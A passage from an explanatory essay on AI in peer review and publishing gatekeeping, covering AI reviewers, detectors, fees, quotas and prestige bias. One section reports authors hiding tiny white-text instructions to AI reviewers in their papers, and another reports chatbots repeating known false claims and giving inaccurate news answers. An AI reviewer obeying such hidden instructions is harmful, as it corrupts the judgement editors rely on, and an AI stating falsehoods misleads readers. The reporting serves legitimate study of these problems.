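Automated reviewers aren't inevitably lenient, though. The one in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) found that three papers the project's own AI system had submitted to a workshop fell below the standard for a leading conference. It agreed with human decisions about as well as two NeurIPS committees had agreed with each other, but that is a low bar, given how often the committees disagreed.

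Models can disagree even when applying the same checklist. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three models the same 20 published medical trials and asked whether each trial met 37 points of CONSORT, the standard rules for reporting trials.

| Model | Average compliance | Trials that met at least 90% of the rules |
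|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 0 of 20 |

A journal that required 90% compliance would accept a quarter of these trials or none of them, depending on which model it used. The models agreed almost completely on whether a report stated the trial's background and aims. They disagreed most about points that need judgement, such as whether the report explained why the trial ended. Trained people also agree only moderately on such points. Nobody scored these 20 trials by hand, so we can't tell which model was most accurate. A trial could also meet all 37 points with invented data.

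### Are AI reviews better than human ones?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest claim for AI reviews. They collected 134 reviews that carefully chosen, well-paid experts had written of 124 papers in a Harvard programme, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews without being told who had written them, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion and contained about a third as many incorrect claims.

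Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, replies that AI judges tend to reason like AI reviewers, and that the editors had not read the papers as closely as their authors or reviewers would. King and Worthington partly anticipated these objections by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and checking the claims in both sets of reviews against the papers. But they didn't measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice produced better papers, which is what journal editors would want to know.

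Smaller studies conflict. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews were by AI.

Li's practical complaint is that journals usually make authors answer every comment, and Li has seen an AI generate more than 30 bullet points about one paper. Answering such a review may take an author much more time than it saves an editor. AAAI didn't require authors to answer the AI review point by point, so its survey can't show how much time this would take.

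A trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested a more limited use of AI. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to a ban on language models, and others to a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5–7% longer.

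The trial probably understates the effect of AI, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to something it prohibited. The result is therefore better evidence of how little such rules change than of whether AI improves reviewing. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed a trial that assigns reviewers to work without AI, with an AI they can question freely, or with one that guides them.

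Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, would let AI reviews help authors improve their papers but leave the decision to publish to an accountable editor. The evidence fits this division fairly well. AI reviewers are good at listing faults, but much less is known about whether they can decide which ones matter.

### When the writer and the checker think alike

Two checkers help most when they miss different errors. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code found 91%, and the errors they found overlapped about as much as we would expect by chance. Together, they would miss only about 2%. The overlap was also about what we would expect by chance for citation errors, but they found far fewer of those, so together they would still miss about 40%.

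Those errors were planted in papers that people had already published as preprints. A model may find it harder to catch mistakes it made itself while writing. If it wrongly believes that a herb is safe in pregnancy, it will say so in a health guide, and it will probably find nothing wrong when it checks the guide later. Unlike a planted error, this one is consistent with both the model's beliefs and the rest of the text, so tests with planted errors may overstate how well models would check AI-generated text.

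The system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* writes papers and reviews them, but its reviewer relies on what the underlying model learned in training and doesn't search the literature. If the model proposes an old idea because it didn't learn about the original, the reviewer may well rate the idea as new. Using a model from another company would help if that model had learned different things, but companies train on much of the same text. A checker that has to open the source is safer because the source doesn't depend on what either model learned.

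Authors can also try to manipulate AI reviewers. *Are we still able to recognize pearls* describes authors who hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, in tiny white letters that people don't notice. ICML hid instructions in papers too, and used them to identify several hundred reviews by people who had broken the rules by giving the papers to a language model.

Legitimate help can weaken a check too. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML let authors run their drafts through a Google tool, which gave private feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour or so. The feedback may well have improved those papers but, as in Fourie's model, a clean result means less once authors can run the editor's software themselves. Authors may also learn to leave out anything the software flags, including unusual ideas. *Are we still able to recognize pearls* argues that machine review could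 favour conventional work in this way, though it presents this as a risk rather than a measured effect.

### The newest intermediary

A machine given only a text can check whether the text contradicts itself, but it needs a reliable source or a new observation to check whether a museum is open or a mushroom is poisonous. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now do part of a news editor's job when they search for sources, choose a few and write an answer to a reader's question. But a reader who never opens the sources sees only the assistant's version of them.

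In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit of how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. In 31% the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. Companies have since replaced the models, so these figures describe the assistants of 2025.

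NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat claims it knows to be false. In August 2025 ten leading chatbots did so 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. They declined to answer 31% of the questions in the earlier test and none in 2025. Declining to answer had been a crude form of gatekeeping, which the companies gave up as their chatbots became more helpful.

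Searching the web helps an assistant only if the pages it finds are reliable. A reader who doubts a machine-written mushroom guide might ask an assistant whether a species is safe to eat. The assistant could cite three websites that agree with the guide without being able to tell that a similar model had written all three.

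## Who is shut out by each kind of filter?

Any filter that stops junk also turns away some sound work, and the writers it turns away are rarely a random sample. Editors, agents and referees had this flaw long before language models, so we should compare a new filter with them rather than with a perfect one.

### What the old gates cost

*Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026) analysed 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. Editors rejected about 80% of *Science* submissions and more than 70% of *Science Advances* submissions without peer review. *Science* accepted 6.1% overall, but some groups did much better than others. The table sorts manuscripts by their corresponding author (the one who deals with the journal) or by team size.

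| Group | Accepted by *Science* | Compared with | Accepted by *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most prestigious fifth of institutions | 11.6% | Two least prestigious fifths | 3.4% |
| United States or Canada | 8.3% | China | 2.5% |
| Ten or more authors | 9.9% | One to five authors | 3.3% |
| Men | 6.4% | Women | 5.3% |

Aaron Clauset, one of the researchers, warns in a University of Vermont news release that none of these findings proves what caused the differences. The researchers could not measure how good the manuscripts were. Famous universities have more money and equipment, and their researchers may do better work. China used to pay researchers for papers in prestigious journals, which probably encouraged some unsuitable submissions. But among authors based in the United States, those with Chinese surnames also did worse at nearly every stage, and Chinese bonuses do not explain this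 well.

The most prestigious institutions had the largest advantage when editors first screened manuscripts. The advantage was about a third as large when editors decided on papers that reviewers had read. Reviewers who study a paper closely may rely less on its author's reputation. Or the gap may have shrunk because editors had already rejected most manuscripts from less famous places, so that only unusually strong ones reached reviewers. If the first explanation is right, journals with less time for each submission will rely more on reputation. In CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science*, Clauset says that the two journals mostly treat "the science as the science", but that this is "not a totally clean bill of health".

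*Pandora's Box* describes an experiment from the University of Innsbruck that isolated the effect of an author's name. The team invited 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known former student Sabiou Inoua. Of those who saw only Smith's name, 38.5% agreed, compared with 28.5% of those who saw only Inoua's. The team then randomly assigned reviewers who had agreed without seeing any name to versions of the same text that named Smith, Inoua or no author. Of these reviewers, 23% recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw Inoua's.

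That was a single paper with an exceptionally famous author. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled studies of this kind are few and can contradict each other. Card and DellaVigna, for example, found that economics journals held well-published authors to a higher standard.

In the best-known test, Peters and Ceci (1982, *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*) took 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments and resubmitted them to the same journals 18 to 32 months after publication. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions, so nine articles went through review. The journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

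*A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* calls Peters and Ceci's study the most famous evidence of bias against authors, but also widely criticised. One problem is that the journals rejected 80% of all submissions. If they had judged the nine resubmitted articles like any others, they would have had a 44% chance of rejecting at least eight. The study also had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under the original names. But if the second set of reviewers had accepted half of what the first set accepted, as at NeurIPS, the chance of eight or more rejections would have been only 2%. So either the unknown names hurt the articles, or psychology reviewers agreed with one another even less than NeurIPS committees do.

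Trade publishers don't release data on the manuscripts they refuse, so researchers know less about whose work they reject. In 2020 Richard Jean So and Gus Wezerek reported in *The New York Times* that white authors wrote 95% of 7,124 works of fiction that major American publishers published between 1950 and 2018. The share was still 89% in 2018, when about 60% of Americans were non-Hispanic white. These figures don't show whether agents and publishers turned other writers away or whether those writers had given up earlier.

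Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, describes Peters and Ceci's study as an extension of an earlier test with a novel by Jerzy Kosinski. In the 1970s the writer Chuck Ross typed out Kosinski's *Steps*, which had won the National Book Award, and sent it to 14 publishers and 13 agents under an invented name. All of them rejected it without recognising it. But they rejected almost everything from unknown writers, so the test has the same weakness as Peters and Ceci's.

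### Fees and quotas

A submission fee shuts out authors who have to pay it themselves. Lawford shows that a fee can exclude them completely once manuscripts become easy to produce, even if it did not before. Suppose a journal can handle an average of two submissions per author, and half the authors feel a fee twice as strongly as the other half, perhaps because no employer refunds it. If everyone has five manuscripts, in Lawford's model the refunded authors submit three on average and the others one. If AI gives everyone eight manuscripts, the journal has to raise the fee by a quarter to keep the same load. The refunded authors then submit four on average, and the others submit nothing.

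In this example, the excluded authors write manuscripts as good as anyone else's, and they are likely to be people who already publish less. *Language, economic and gender disparities*, a survey of 908 environmental scientists, found that women from low-income countries who weren't native English speakers had published up to 70% fewer papers in English than men from rich countries who were native speakers. A journal can waive its fee for authors in poor countries, but that doesn't help an unemployed graduate in Chicago.

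A quota limits rich and poor authors equally, but it can shut out doctoral students if a journal counts each paper against everyone who signed it, as the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will under its cap of three a year. If a professor supervises five doctoral students and signs one paper with each, two of the students will have to wait until the next year, go to another journal or publish without their supervisor. The journal's limit on desk rejections also gives the professor a reason to submit the safest papers first.

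Lawford warns that counting a paper in full against every co-author may discourage collaboration. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* instead uses a formula that accounts for co-authorship. The choice of rule will matter more over time because teams are growing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that the average number of authors per paper was already rising before 2022 in all five disciplines it examined, so AI didn't start the trend.

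### Who will vouch for you?

Some filters depend on who the author knows. The preprint server arXiv requires newcomers to have an endorsement, typically from somebody who already has papers there in the same field. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor, but a retired engineer or a teacher with a good proof has to write to strangers, who probably receive many such requests and have little to gain from reading them. AI makes this worse, because a crank's proof may now look as professional as a good one.

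ICLR's limit on papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors has a similar effect on teams of beginners, however good their work is. The limit is fair in one way, since these teams use reviewing time but can't review papers in return.

Identity checks are hard on people who have a reason to hide their names. A novelist with a pen name loses little if the checking company knows the real name and readers don't, but a dissident or a whistleblower may not trust any company with theirs. Editors can protect unknown authors by hiding names from reviewers while the organisers use the names to enforce quotas. STOC's decision to publish submissions with names shows reviewers who wrote them, which helps famous authors and hurts unknown ones if the Innsbruck result holds in computer science.

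### Do detectors still accuse non-native writers?

AI detectors got a bad reputation in 2023, when researchers tested seven of them on essays from an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but hardly any by American eighth-graders. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a small vocabulary write predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the word choice in the non-native essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

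The best commercial detectors no longer seem to have this fault. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used GPTZero to check the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none from the three years before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence that it made more mistakes with international applicants or people who had taken an English test. The latest version of Pangram, another detector, flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before AI text was common, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

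*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free, publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. One detector flagged none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. The table shows results for four of the detectors on the same manuscripts before and after professional English editing.

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
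|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |

The manuscripts came from the editing company Wordvice, which employs one of the three researchers and might benefit from a finding that editing helps. But the edits raised the scores given by some detectors and lowered those given by others. An editor at a small magazine who uses a free detector could easily repeat the injustice of 2023, while one who pays for a good detector probably won't.

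The evidence about other groups is thin. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and from general forums. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others, a small but statistically significant gap. However, the detector dates from 2019, and the researchers couldn't know which writers were autistic. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Teachers can make such accusations without software, so a better detector wouldn't necessarily stop them.

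### An accurate detector can still be unfair

A detector that never flags purely human prose may still flag people who had AI polish text they wrote themselves. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 642 published abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 from 2013 to 2015, so their true error rate on such text is probably below 1%. The team then had Google's Gemini rewrite each abstract to improve the prose, without showing it the rest of the paper. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

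Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the publisher's rules. A publisher that bans AI rewriting would want them, while one that allows help with language would be accusing authors of something it permits. Gemini was also told to do more than correct grammar, so authors who use AI only for that should be flagged less often.

In the same study, the two detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI-written abstracts after the team ran them through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewords text to evade detection. An author who openly uses a chatbot to tidy up awkward English therefore runs a greater risk of being flagged than one who has it write the whole text and then pays to disguise it.

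People who write in a second language have the most reason to ask AI for help with their writing. In Isley's study, 69% of international applicants in 2025 had at least one essay that GPTZero attributed mainly to AI, compared with 39% of Americans, although the programme banned AI. The programme didn't use detection software, but its staff could often guess which essays were AI-written and gave them lower marks. Each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for around 400 other characteristics. International applicants would lose more from strict enforcement even if the detector were perfect. This may be fair if the essays are a test of English, but it's much harder to defend for a scientific paper, where the reader wants to know whether the result is right.

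### Certificates and legal responsibility

A certificate of human authorship leaves out anyone who can't or won't sign. The Authors Guild's scheme shuts out authors published only abroad, and its ban on AI rewriting again affects second-language writers most. If the certificate became common, readers might suspect books without it, including human-written books whose authors had never heard of it.

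A stricter certificate would require drafts. Authors who work on one computer with automatic backups could supply them easily. Honest authors who dictate, use library computers or overwrite a single file might have none.

Legal responsibility burdens small publishers most, because a check costs the same however many copies they sell. At Factual's starting price of $12,000, a full fact-check adds $12 a copy to a book that sells 1,000 copies and 24 cents to one that sells 50,000. A small press can't spread that cost over a long list of titles or call on staff lawyers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a small press with an AI-drafted book could pay for a cheaper expert review or label the text as AI-generated. Publishers have the most to lose if they depend on AI because they can't afford human translators or writers, and if their readers would take the label as a warning.

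### What AI gave to writers outside the gates

These costs fall partly on people whom AI has helped. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the study of more than two million preprints mentioned earlier, tracked researchers before and after the wording of their abstracts first showed signs of AI. They then posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, than similar researchers who showed no such signs. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

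Kusumegi's team doesn't claim that AI caused all of this. Some of these researchers might have written more anyway, and the more abstracts someone writes, the more chances the detection method has to flag one. Guessing a person's first language from their name and employer is also crude. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if AI saves the most work for those who find English hardest.

Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science*, found a similar pattern in the style of 5.65 million articles. Since 2022, AI-assisted papers from non-English-speaking countries have moved closer to the style of American scientists than other papers from those countries have. The shift was largest for papers with no foreign co-author from countries whose national language is most unlike English. It was tiny, about 0.4% by 2024 on the team's measure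 of similarity, and a more American style doesn't make a paper's results more accurate.

AI may also be ending the advantage of good English just as more people become able to write it. In Kusumegi's data, more complex language was associated with a higher chance of reaching a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The team worries that editors who can no longer learn much from the writing will rely more on the author's reputation and institution. A researcher in Hanoi who writes as fluently as one at Harvard could then still be at a disadvantage. Hiding authors' names and institutions from editors at the first screening would prevent this. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if *Science* did this for about a third of a year's submissions, it could detect effects of prestige, country or team size even if they were only half as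 large as the team estimates.

Writers of books gained less access from AI, because Amazon's shop was already open to them.

### Costs and appeals

A wrong decision does less harm when the author can challenge it, but to do that the author has to know which filter was responsible. A journal that charges $125 posts the fee on its website. An agent who loses interest in a novel because a detector flagged it may not reply, so the author can't offer drafts as evidence of writing it. The new filters also add to the old ones, so a paper that gets past a quota still has to get past an editor.

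| Filter | What it checks | Who pays | Whom it wrongly excludes | Possible appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor or agent | Promise, fit or likely sales | The publisher or journal, in staff time | Good writers without a reputation or contacts | Usually only trying another publisher or journal |
| Submission fee | Willingness to pay | The author or an employer | Unfunded authors with sound work | A waiver, where the journal offers one |
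| Quota | Number of submissions | Prolific authors and their co-authors | Juniors whose supervisors have used up their slots | Waiting, going elsewhere or, at Amazon, asking for an exception |
| Endorsement | Whether an established author will vouch for a newcomer | The newcomer and the endorser, in time | Outsiders with no contacts in the field | Finding another endorser |
| Identity check | Whether the author is a real, known person | The author, in money and privacy | Writers who need to stay anonymous | Little, because the filter depends on the name |
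| AI detector | Wording | The editor or shop, for the software, and flagged authors, in time | Authors flagged by poor software, or for AI help that the rules permit | Showing drafts, if anyone agrees to look at them |
| Human-authorship certificate | The author's promise, and possibly drafts | The author | Honest authors without records, or from countries the scheme leaves out | Publishing without the mark |
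| Named legal responsibility | Whether somebody will answer for the text | The publisher | Small presses that can't afford a proper review | In the EU, labelling the text instead |
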